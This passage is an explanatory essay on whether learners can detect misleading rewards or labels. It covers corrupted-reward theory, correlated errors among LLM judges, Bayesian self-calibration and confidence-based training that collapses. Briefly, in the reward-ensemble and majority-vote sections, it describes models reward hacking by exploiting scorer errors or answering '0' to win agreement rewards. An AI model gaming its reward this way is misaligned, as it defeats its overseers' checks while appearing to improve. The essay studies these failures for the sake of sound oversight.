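The same problem appears in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. In the Monitor-Trust-Regulator paper's classification experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network with 256 hidden units for 20,000 steps. For the first 6,000 steps, they relabelled every example of class 3 as 8 and every example of class 5 as 6. They used the correct labels for the remaining 14,000.

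The entropy of the network's predictions fell quickly during the false phase. This makes sense because the false labels were consistent. If the researchers had relabelled a random half of the 3s as 8s, the best prediction for a 3 would have been an even split between 3 and 8, which has an entropy of 0.69 (ln 2). They relabelled all of them, so the best prediction was 8 with certainty, which has an entropy of 0. The false task may even have been a little easier than the true one, since the network had to choose among eight labels instead of ten.

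After the labels were corrected, the network reached about 98 percent accuracy on correctly labelled test data, and its entropy stayed low. Zhang and colleagues call this epistemic lock-in. They argue that performance recovered while the network's internal beliefs remained distorted by the early labels. But one would also expect low entropy from any network that is right 98 percent of the time. To show lock-in, they would have to train a second network on correct labels throughout and find that its entropy settled at a different level, but they don't describe doing this.

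The missing control also affects the AUROC of 0.81 for distinguishing the false phase from the correct one. High entropy counted as a sign of the false phase, but every new network starts with high entropy. If entropy fell at every step, it would separate the first 6,000 steps from later ones with an AUROC of 1, even if every label had been correct.

A run with correct labels would show how much of the 0.81 comes from training time alone, but any remaining difference could come from the easier eight-label task. A better test would put the false labels in the middle of training, so that the high entropy of a new network counted against the signal instead of for it.

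Their early inverted-reward test, in which trust started low and rose later, has a similar weakness. The robot received −r instead of r for the first 30 percent of training, but its learning rate decreased steadily throughout the run. The policy would therefore probably have changed less and less with each update whatever the rewards were, and experience trust depends partly on policy drift. Another run with the same settings had true rewards for the first 30 percent and could serve as a partial control, but Zhang and colleagues report no comparison of trust in the two runs over that period.

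Even a clear difference between those two runs would be hard to interpret. Suppose a third robot's designers want the opposite behaviour and reward it truthfully with −r. During the first phase, it receives the same data as the robot with inverted rewards, so its trust must be just as low on average, although nothing it receives is false. Low trust in that phase could mean that the opposite task is harder to learn or that the robot has only just started, but it couldn't show that the learner had detected a falsehood.

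### A model that agrees with itself

Researchers can test agreement on a larger scale with language models because they can ask questions with known answers and sample many responses. A technique called self-consistency samples several responses to a question and takes the most common answer. Some developers also train models by rewarding responses that match this majority answer.

Taking a majority vote amplifies whichever answer the model already gives most often. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, the majority of 65 independent responses is right only about 5 percent of the time. If the percentages were reversed, voting would raise accuracy from 60 to about 95 percent.

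*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting hurts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, using 64 sampled responses per question from each of two small language models. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because a few questions gained a great deal (up to 70 percentage points). The averages therefore hide the drop in accuracy on most questions.

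High agreement was also a poor predictor of correct answers. When Qwen's responses agreed most, its majority answer was correct 52.5 percent of the time. Llama's was correct 28.6 percent of the time, less often than when its responses agreed least. Bahuguna couldn't explain this failure. Both models are small and do poorly on these questions, and Llama did little better than guessing, so the percentages are weak evidence about stronger models.

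Bahuguna also sampled Qwen again and measured how strongly it preferred the letter it chose over the other options. Among responses that disagreed with the majority, the median preference was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of about 700 million to one. The same model could therefore give different answers to one question and be almost certain of each. This is probably because the model writes out its reasoning before giving the letter, and the reasoning leaves little doubt about which letter comes next. Across different questions, the preference was slightly stronger for correct responses than for incorrect ones, but Bahuguna found no clear difference among responses to the same question.

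Shared preferences are enough to produce confident wrong majorities, even if the responses don't influence each other. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compared the observed agreement on wrong answers with what simple statistical models predict. For the open-weight language models in the study, whose parameters anyone can download, it found that the statistical models essentially accounted for this agreement. More samples from the same language model would give a better estimate of what it prefers, but wouldn't show whether that preference is right.

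Further training can make the problem worse, even when a program checks every answer. In *Momentum for Reasoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. They tracked entropy at critical tokens, the 5 to 10 percent of tokens where the model is most uncertain and training has changed its probabilities the most. Entropy fell faster in incorrect responses than in correct ones and ended lower, so by the end of training the model was more confident at these tokens when it was wrong than when it was right.

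Part of the reason may be that as the model learns to solve questions it used to answer inconsistently, a larger share of its remaining errors comes from questions where it makes the same mistake every time. The training method does little to correct these errors because it compares each response with the others to the same question. When all of them are wrong, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. Whatever the cause, an engineer who took rising confidence as evidence of good learning would be most reassured by the wrong responses.

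### Models that agree with each other

Separately trained models often make the same mistakes, so asking several of them may not be much safer than asking one model many times. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote often went to an attractive wrong option.

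Correlation between errors reduces the amount of evidence in a vote. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is the same as for

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to language models that judge which of two responses is better. Their ten judges, which were five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.206. They were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

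More accurate judges were not more independent. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each judge was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 8 percent of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64 percent of items, and when they agreed, they would be wrong about 0.75 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8 percent of items, and agreement lowers the chance of error only from 8 to about 5 percent. Correlated errors don't necessarily make a majority vote less accurate than the individual judges. The three frontier judges reached 93.3 percent by majority,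 slightly above their average of 92. But their unanimity is much weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to 2.18 independent models. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. A reader who knew only that the judges agreed could not have told the 51 items from the 290.

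These failures matter for learning when the judges supply the reward. Developers often train language models on scores from a reward model, which imitates human judgements. Some combine several reward models into an ensemble so that no single model's errors dominate. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that such ensembles reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Even these ensembles did not stop reward hacking, because all their members had similar patterns of error.

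Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why averaging stops helping. Suppose each judge's error is c + u, where c is an error that all judges share and u is the judge's own independent error. The average score of J judges then has an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

If the shared part has a variance of 1 and the individual part a variance of 4, a single judge has an error variance of 5, four judges together have 2, and sixteen have 1.25. Adding more judges never brings it below 1. Disagreement between the judges depends only on the individual part, u, so it would stay the same if the shared error became ten times as large.

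They also prove that nobody can find the shared error from the scores alone. Each score is the sum of the response's true quality and the judge's error. Adding any pattern of differences between responses to the true quality, and subtracting it from every judge's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. The same scores could therefore come from judges who are right or from judges who all share a mistake. Telling these cases apart requires an independent measure of quality or further assumptions about the errors.

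People show a similar pattern. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), the psychologist Asher Koriat reported that people answering two-choice general-knowledge questions were more confident in answers that most other people also chose. Confident answers were therefore more accurate than unconfident ones on questions that most people got right, but less accurate on questions that most people got wrong. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), he took the more confident answer from each pair of people, which improved accuracy when the majority was right and reduced it when the majority was wrong.

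### When agreement is good evidence

On many tasks, agreement still separates right answers from wrong ones quite well. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) compared several lines of reasoning from the same model. Error rates were typically between 40 and 70 percent when the lines of reasoning disagreed, and generally below 15 percent when they all agreed. The pattern held for five models and three benchmarks.

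Agreement can be strong evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 51.2 percent of questions and all three are wrong on 0.8 percent, so a unanimous answer is correct more than 98 percent of the time. But if each judge were right only 40 percent of the time, their unanimous answers would usually be wrong, even with independent errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) models consensus among several language models and finds that its accuracy rises as their errors become less correlated. Some error remains where all the models give the same wrong answer, and no measure of agreement can detect it.

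When a question has many possible answers, whether agreement indicates correctness also depends on how spread out the model's wrong answers are. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, give an exact condition. Suppose the most common wrong answer makes up at most 1/L of all wrong answers. Its share of all answers is then also at most 1/L, so any answer with a larger share must be correct. If errors are spread evenly over four wrong answers, L is 4, and any answer with a share above 25 percent must be correct. If every wrong answer is the same, L is 1, and no level of agreement guarantees correctness.

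They tested agreement by charting the same data in eight styles and asking three models questions about the charts. Agreement across styles predicted correct answers better than token probabilities did for two of the models, and about as well for the third. When the most common answer was wrong, however, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, so agreement would typically have to exceed 67 to 75 percent to guarantee a correct answer. An engineer can't calculate L without knowing which answers are right, so she has to measure it on questions with known answers and assume that it stays the same elsewhere.

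Choosing different sources can make their errors more independent. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of different models from one company (0.40), but the correlation between frontier and small open-weight judges was only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the researchers needed trusted answers to measure these correlations, and the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three best frontier judges.

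The corresponding condition for a trust variable is that faults disturb learning irregularly. Zhang and colleagues corrupted half of the rewards in the main self-doubt experiment by adding a random number between −10 and 10. For any fixed set of value estimates, this adds about 16.7 to the variance of the TD errors, so VPES can detect it. Inverting every reward adds nothing to the variance. An engineer who relies on VPES assumes that false rewards will resemble the random numbers more than the inverted rewards. This assumption may be reasonable for a loose cable, which cuts out unpredictably, but it is a bad one for a shower that short-circuits the sensor the same way every time.

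## Whether a learner can detect from the inside that it is being misled

VPES works only for irregular faults, and no internal signal can work for every kind. Everitt and colleagues proved that if there is no limit on how rewards can be false, no learning method can reliably work around the false ones. Their proof covers every signal that a learner computes from its own experience.

### Two worlds with the same readings

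Everitt and colleagues add one element to the standard account of reinforcement learning, a corruption function C. In state s the true reward is R(s), a number between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged where the sensor works. The agent knows neither R nor C, only which combinations of them are possible.

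They measure failure by regret, the amount of true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret it could have in any possible world. Their no-free-lunch theorem applies when every reward function and every corruption function is possible:

worst-case regret of any policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function is adjusted so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Because r and 1 − r add up to 1 at each step, its total true rewards in the two worlds add up to the number of steps, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other.

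Suppose the household robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and the robot has 100 steps to divide between the two rooms. The readings may be true, or the robot may be in a mirror world where the shower is worth 0, the kitchen is worth 1, and the sensor reverses both. A robot that spends 70 steps in the shower earns 70 if the readings are true and 30 in the mirror world, where it could have earned 100, so its worst-case regret is 70. An even split lowers this to 50, and no policy does better. Staying in either room for all 100 steps is worst, with a worst-case regret of 100.

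The theorem is about lost reward, but its proof also rules out an internal warning. VPES, policy drift, entropy and anything else the robot could compute from its history have the same probability distribution in both worlds, so none of them can distinguish the worlds with an AUROC above 0.5. This limit is stricter than VPES's failure to detect the inverted rewards. The two learners in that case received different readings, which a better signal might have distinguished.

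A designer could build in the belief that reversed sensors are rare, which may be sensible, but that would not help the robot detect a reversal. If the robot starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its readings are true, the odds are still 99 to 1 after a million readings, because each reading is equally probable whether or not the sensors are reversed.

Everitt and colleagues also show that limiting the number of faults may not be enough. They consider an agent that treats each reading only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward it expects. Suppose there are ten rooms with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two readings are false. After exploring them all, the agent settles in the room it expects to be best, say the one that reads 1. But that room may really be worth 0.1, and the room that reads 0.1 may really be worth 1. In that case, the agent loses 0.9 at every step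 for as long as it runs. With n rooms, the loss is 1 − 1/n per step. The same argument applies whichever room the agent favours, as long as its beliefs single one out.

### What decoupled feedback adds

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If being in the shower inflates a robot's reward reading, nothing the robot observes elsewhere can reveal the error. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" when an agent in one state can also learn the reward of another, as when the robot asks a person in the kitchen what showering is worth.

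If the shower reads 1 and the kitchen reads 0, and at most one of the two rooms corrupts what the robot observes there, ordinary feedback leaves three possibilities: both readings are true, the shower is really worth 0, or the kitchen is really worth 1. With decoupled feedback, the robot gets readings for both rooms while in each room. If the two sets of readings agree, they must be correct, because otherwise both rooms would have to be faulty. If they disagree about the shower, the robot knows that something is wrong but not which reading to believe. Readings from a third room would settle the disagreement by majority.

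Everitt and colleagues generalise this into a theorem. Let q be the largest possible number of corrupt states. An agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state that the designers have made safe from corruption or from more than 2q different states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes each state's reward from only one state, so without safe states it meets this condition only when q is 0, meaning that no states are corrupt.

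The theorem deals with faults that depend on where the robot is. It doesn't cover the case where the person in the kitchen is mistaken about showers, because she will be mistaken wherever the robot asks her. The robot also cannot distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every state is consistently corrupt, so somebody has to supply the limit q.

A second source of information doesn't help an agent detect a fault if the same fault affects both sources. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that learns what a person wants by watching her act. In one room, it always sees her choosing to stay. She may prefer that room, or she may be trying to leave while the agent misperceives her actions there. Both explanations predict the same observations. An agent that considers misperception less likely will stay in that room permanently, even if she wanted the other one.

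### The case for slower signals

Proposition 1 of the Monitor-Trust-Regulator paper, by Zhang and colleagues, is about learners that rely only on instantaneous performance signals, such as the latest reward or loss. It assumes that the learner cannot observe which experiences are reliable, that true and false experiences look alike individually, and that the learner's actions affect what it experiences next. According to the proposition, such a learner can then settle on systematically wrong beliefs and be unable to recover without outside labels. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to use evidence from the learner's dynamics over longer periods.

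They give a paragraph of intuition for the proposition but no proof, and they list a formal analysis as future work. Part of the claim is easy to establish with the mirror worlds, since a robot that maximises its observed reward settles in the shower in both worlds and is wrong in one of them. But slow signals also fail in this example, because the robot's policy drifts the same way in both worlds however long a monitor watches it. If only outside labels could correct the robot's beliefs, then its own learning dynamics cannot correct them.

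Slower signals may help in less extreme cases. A monitor that tracks policy drift over 50 updates draws only on the robot's experience, but it may keep information that the learner discards by looking at one reward at a time. For example, if a sensor in an unchanging room alternates between 1 and 0, the problem is detectable only by comparing readings.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small test without reinforcement learning. The learner's beliefs converged to the true value with self-diagnosis but kept oscillating around it without. They call self-diagnosis necessary in such settings, but a comparison with and without one method cannot show that no other method would work. The failure in this test also differs from the one in Proposition 1, because the unaided learner never settled, whereas the proposition is about learners that settle on something false. Elsewhere in the paper, they call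 the question of when internal signals carry enough information open.

### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

A learner can become confidently wrong even if every observation is true. This happens under misspecification, when none of the hypotheses it considers is correct. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, but the learner considers only 0.6 and 0.9 and initially thinks they are equally likely.

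Each toss multiplies the odds of 0.6 against 0.9 by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the result. Heads multiplies them by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and tails by 0.4/0.1, or 4. On a logarithmic scale, as *Learning without recall in directed circles and rooted trees* (2016) sets out for a single Bayesian agent, the updates simply add up. Heads contributes −0.405 and tails 1.386, so the expected change per toss is

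0.7 × (−0.405) + 0.3 × 1.386 ≈ 0.132

After 100 tosses the expected log-odds are about 13.2, or odds of roughly 500,000 to 1 in favour of 0.6, a false hypothesis. In about one run in twenty, the learner prefers 0.9 at that point by chance. With more tosses the log-odds for 0.6 keep growing without limit. The learner's predictions also become very steady, because it ends up giving heads a probability of 0.6 every time, so a measure of stability would not reveal the problem.

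*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves that a Bayesian's probabilities eventually concentrate on the true theory, provided that this theory had a prior probability above zero. The coin learner gave 0.7 a prior probability of zero, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

Unlike the robot in the mirror worlds, the coin learner has the evidence it needs to notice the problem. If the probability of heads were 0.6, then 1,000 tosses should give about 600 heads, with a standard deviation of about 15. The actual count will be near 700, more than six standard deviations away. The odds don't reveal this because they compare the two hypotheses only with each other. The learner would have to compare the hypothesis it considers more likely with the data, and allow for the possibility that neither hypothesis is good.

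Checking predictions against observations can expose hypotheses that fit poorly, but it can't expose false observations that fit one of the hypotheses. Suppose a learner considers every possible bias of a coin, but the person who reports the tosses swaps heads and tails. If the coin lands heads 30 percent of the time, the learner settles on a 0.7 probability of heads, and its predictions match the reports.

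### Why a learner expects to be right

A learner needs some method to estimate its own reliability. Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, asked how much a method's favorable estimate of its own accuracy is worth. He defines an inductive method as a systematic way of turning evidence into degrees of belief. Such a method can be used to estimate the accuracy of any inductive method, including itself, and Lewis calls it immodest if its estimate of its own accuracy is at least as high as its estimate for every rival. He compares the situation to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where a reader would have to know which magazine to trust before she could use the rankings.

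Lewis treats immodesty as a minimum requirement because if a method rates a rival as more accurate, anyone who trusts the method should switch to the rival. But the requirement is easy to meet, as in the story he retells of a crystal-gazer who looked into her ball to find out whether crystal-gazing was reliable and saw the answer "Yes".

Lewis also thought that the only immodest method was sometimes absurd. Rudolf Carnap had described a family of methods that predict from observed frequencies after adding λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the possible kinds. After one red ball from an urn of red and blue balls, the method with λ = 2 gives a probability of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 2/3, that the next ball is red. With λ = 0 the probability is 1, which means being certain after a single ball. Lewis calculated that λ = 0 was the only immodest choice in this case. A critic soon replied that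 Lewis had set up the equations wrongly and that every admissible method in the family is immodest, so the test excludes none of them. On either view, a method's high rating of itself does not show that it is a good method.

A result by the statistician Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, is more troubling for anyone who hopes that a learner will notice its own failures. Dawid considers a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and then learns whether it rained. She is coherent, which means that no combination of bets she considers fair would guarantee her a loss. Pick out any endless series of days, deciding on each day before its weather is known. Let p be the share of the chosen days so far on which it rained, and π her average forecast for them. Dawid proves that she must be certain, with probability 1, that

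p − π → 0

A coherent forecaster is therefore sure that she will be well calibrated in the long run, and no track record can change her mind. Suppose that each day she states her median forecast for the next day's temperature, the value she thinks the temperature is as likely as not to exceed. Over 100 days, the temperature exceeds her median 80 times. By her own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was below one in a billion. She must still think tomorrow's temperature has a one-half chance of exceeding her median, because her forecast already takes the whole record into account. Dawid concludes that correcting her sequential forecasts in light of this record would make her incoherent. If a learning agent's confidence in its own learning worked this way, it would be useless as a safety signal, because no amount of failure could lower it.

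*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) describes a similar guarantee. A Bayesian who gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 1 percent can be sure that the data have at most a 5 percent chance of raising that probability above 20 percent. But this calculation relies on the prior, so the guarantee gives little assurance to someone who doubts the prior.

A forecaster who is willing to give up her model can still learn from her record if she applies the right test. Suppose it rains on 80 percent of days after a rainy day and on 20 percent of days after a dry one, so that it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who treats the days as independent will end up forecasting about 50 percent every day, and over the whole year she will look well calibrated. If she thinks to examine only the days that follow rain, she will find that she forecast about 50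 percent and it rained on 80 percent of them. Dawid uses a case of this kind to show that overall calibration can be a poor test of a model.

No forecaster can be calibrated in every possible world. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved this by making the chance of rain depend on the forecast. If the forecast x is at most 0.5, the chance of rain is x + 0.5, and otherwise it is 1 − x. A forecast of 30 percent leads to rain 80 percent of the time, and a forecast of 80 percent leads to rain 20 percent of the time. No forecast matches the chance it produces. Weather doesn't respond to forecasts this way, but an adversary who could read a learner's predictions might.

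### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, uses such results to object to Bayesianism as an account of rationality ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). He considers a learner that sees an endless string of ones and zeros, one digit at a time, and has to decide whether the whole string has a certain property, such as eventually staying constant. A robot faces this problem if it has to predict whether its sensor will eventually stick at one value forever. No finite record can settle the question, because a sensor that seems stuck may later change its reading.

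Belot calls a learner open-minded if, whatever it has seen, some further readings would bring its probability for the property to at least one half and others would bring it below. Someone can mislead any such learner indefinitely by alternating between readings that raise the probability to at least one half and readings that push it below. Belot shows that the strings of readings that defeat an open-minded learner are typical, in a technical sense from topology, and that every learner, open-minded or not, fails on infinitely many strings. Non-Bayesian methods fail too, but Belot objects to the Bayesian learner's confidence. It must assign probability zero to the set of strings on which it fails, and so must be certain of success at a task where failure is the norm.

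One reply is to drop countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an endless list of mutually exclusive cases is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without it, a learner can doubt that it will converge to the truth. For instance, it could assign probability one half to "every reading will be 1" and one half to "a 0 will appear at some point", while assigning zero to each particular time for the first 0. Seeing more ones would then never move it from one half, so if every reading is 1, it will never find out, and it knows this in advance. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) is part of a continuing debate about how convergence and additivity are related.

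In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues object to Belot's standard instead. They argue that the topological conditions behind his criticism are self-defeating, because meeting them would require extreme prior opinions about matters such as long-run frequencies. They call a scientist modest if the scientist's opinions respond to new facts in a way that helps resolve disputes. In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart reply that Belot never endorsed such strong conditions and that a better version of his argument survives.

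The dispute is about what rationality demands, and an engineer doesn't have to settle it. As Belot notes, several philosophers, some of them Bayesians, had already pointed out that the convergence theorems describe what a learner believes about its own future and don't show that it will reach the truth. Cisewski and colleagues' version of modesty doesn't protect the robot in the mirror worlds either, because the new facts it could respond to are the same in both.

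### The circularity argument

These results suggest a general argument against self-checking, which philosophers discuss under the name of epistemic circularity. It has three premises:

1. Whatever a learner uses to check its learning comes from the same learning process.
2. A check that relies on the process it is checking will pass whether or not the process is sound.
3. A check that passes either way provides no evidence.

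If all three were true, no learner could gain evidence about its own reliability.

The premise about evidence is the most secure. Suppose the robot tests its reward sensor by comparing each reading with a belief about the reward that it formed from that same reading. The two will agree every time, whether or not the sensor is broken, so even a thousand agreements don't change the odds of a fault.

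But many checks that rely on the process can still reveal its faults. The coin learner's hypothesis came from the same tosses that refuted it, and the forecaster's own records revealed her mistake about rainy days. A process that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, and a learner can find the contradiction without outside help. This is the strongest reply to the circularity argument, and it makes a failed self-check a clear sign of trouble. The value of passing depends on whether the possible faults would show up in the check.

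Suppose the robot returns to a room ten times and compares the reward readings. On each visit, a working sensor gives the same reading as before with probability 0.95, and a sensor with a loose cable with probability 0.5. A short-circuited sensor always gives the same reading. At the start, the robot considers a working sensor 90 percent likely and each of the two faults 5 percent likely. If all ten comparisons agree, they practically rule out the loose cable, which had about a one in a thousand chance of passing. But the probability of a short circuit rises from 5 to 8.5 percent, because a short-circuited sensor passes this test more reliably than a working one. The total probability of a fault therefore falls only from 10 to 8.5 percent.

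The premise that everything comes from the same process is true of a robot with one reward sensor, but not of a robot that can also ask someone in the kitchen. A defender of the argument can reply that the robot still relies on itself to hear and interpret the answer. That is true, but it is also true of people. Salmon introduces Hume's problem of induction by observing that science claims laws that hold for all of space and time, far beyond what people can inspect directly. Nobody can test whether it is right to reason from the observed to the unobserved without reasoning that way. Lewis makes the corresponding point that one needs an inductive method even to estimate which method is best.

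A learner therefore has to trust its own processes to some extent, and it is not unreasonable for doing so. The engineer has less reason to rely on the robot's confidence in its learning, because she can walk into the bathroom and see what the robot is doing. If she uses only that confidence, she gives up evidence that the robot cannot get through its sensor.

### What makes detection possible

The theory leaves two ways for a learner to detect from the inside that it is being misled. One is to assume something about how errors arise. The check on repeated readings works if faults are irregular, and the check on the coin learner's predictions works if the reports are honest. The learner's data cannot fully justify such assumptions, because in the mirror worlds the data are the same whether or not the assumptions hold. The assumptions have to come from people who know something about the sensor,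 the environment or the likely adversaries.

An assumption can also limit the damage when the learner detects nothing. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that chooses at random among all the states with high observed rewards, instead of going to the highest. They assume that the agent can reach every state and stay there, that good states are plentiful, and that at most a fraction f of all states is corrupt. With the best threshold for "high", the average regret per step is at most

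1 − (1 − √f)²

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this comes to about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the agents that settle on a single favourite. The robot would probably avoid the shower simply because there are so many other good places, and it would never learn that the shower's reading was false.

The other route is a second source of evidence, such as a safe state in which a supervisor evaluates what the robot did elsewhere. The second source has to fail independently of the first, or at least in different circumstances. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) points out that an agent does not know whether its sources are independent, and that in real social networks they usually aren't. If two reward sensors were on the same circuit, both would read 1 in the shower, and the robot would count their agreement as confirmation, although an engineer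 could discover the shared circuit by looking at the wiring.

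## What happens when confidence becomes the training target

When a language model learns to solve mathematics problems, a list of correct answers gives developers a way to check its progress besides its own confidence. Such lists are expensive, and for the hardest problems nobody may have one. Some developers therefore reward the model for being confident instead. This is the hardest test of the premise that a signal keeps its meaning under training, because every update pushes the model to become more confident whether or not its answers improve.

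Early results were encouraging. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) split responses into steps and measured which final answer the model favoured after each one. The model usually settled on its answer early in correct responses and wavered for longer in incorrect ones. The researchers rewarded this consistency and added a bonus for exploration. One small model rose from 65.4 to 68.2 percent on a mathematics benchmark and did slightly better than versions trained on correct answers. But the researchers warned that a model can easily exploit rewards based only on final answers. If it answers "0" to every problem, its answers always match, so a majority vote rewards it every time.

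### Five ways to reward confidence

An intrinsic reward is a training reward computed from the model's own outputs or probabilities, without using correct answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them. In the table, T is the number of tokens in the response, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t, and yₜ is the token the model wrote at that position.

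| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-certainty | −(1/TV) Σₜ Σᵥ ln(V · pₜ(v)) | Probabilities far from uniform |
| Negative entropy | (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v) | Little uncertainty about each token |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ(yₜ) | Likely tokens |
| Sequence probability | p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_T(y_T) | Likely tokens, and few of them |
| Majority vote | 1 if the answer is the most common among the samples, otherwise 0 | Agreement between responses |

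These rewards can rank the confidence of two predictions in opposite orders. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. A model that gives one token a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has a self-certainty of 2.08. If it instead gives two tokens 0.4999 each and the other two 0.0001 each, its self-certainty is 3.57. Self-certainty is higher in the second case because it depends heavily on how close to zero the probabilities of unlikely tokens are. Negative entropy is higher in the first case.

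### How training sharpens a first preference

He and colleagues work out what majority-vote training does to a single problem. Suppose the model's current policy is π. Training looks for a new policy that earns a high average reward r without moving too far from π, and a number β sets how strongly it penalises distance. If the rewards stay fixed, the best new policy has a known form:

π*(y) = π(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

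Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Responses with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies their probability by e^(1/β) before rescaling. All other responses have a reward of 0, so their multiplier is 1. If the majority answer has a total probability p, its new probability is

p* = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In other words, each full round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β).

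Suppose β is 1 and the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.40, the right answer with probability 0.35, and various other answers the rest of the time. If each new policy becomes the starting point for the next round, the probabilities change as follows:

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
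| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.93 while the right answer almost disappears. If the answer that started at 0.40 had been the right one, accuracy would have risen to 0.93 and the rewards would have been the same. An engineer who watched only the reward could not tell the two cases apart.

In practice, one update moves the model only part of the way to π*. He and colleagues prove that p still converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance. Their main statement of the theorem assumes only that p keeps rising, which would allow it to level off at 0.6, for example, but the proof uses the stronger condition. They also tested the result by training on each of four mathematics problems separately. The majority answer's probability rose from between 7 and 15 percent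 to between 98.5 and 99.8 percent after 50 steps.

Sharpening explains why this training can help at first. Suppose a model's individual responses are right 45 percent of the time, but its majority answer is right on 60 percent of problems. Sharpening each problem separately would make the model give its original majority answer every time. Accuracy would rise from 45 to 60 percent and stay there, so this kind of sharpening would not cause a later collapse.

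### Accuracy rises and then falls

The experiments did show a collapse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open-weight model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, the model matched or beat a copy trained on correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell on all three sets.

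They then varied four settings for each of the five rewards. Performance eventually got worse with nearly every combination, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. A weak penalty for departing from the original model delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Taking more samples per problem sped it up. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but lasted the whole first pass with 8 or fewer. Extra samples identify the model's preferred answer more reliably, so training pushes the model harder towards it.

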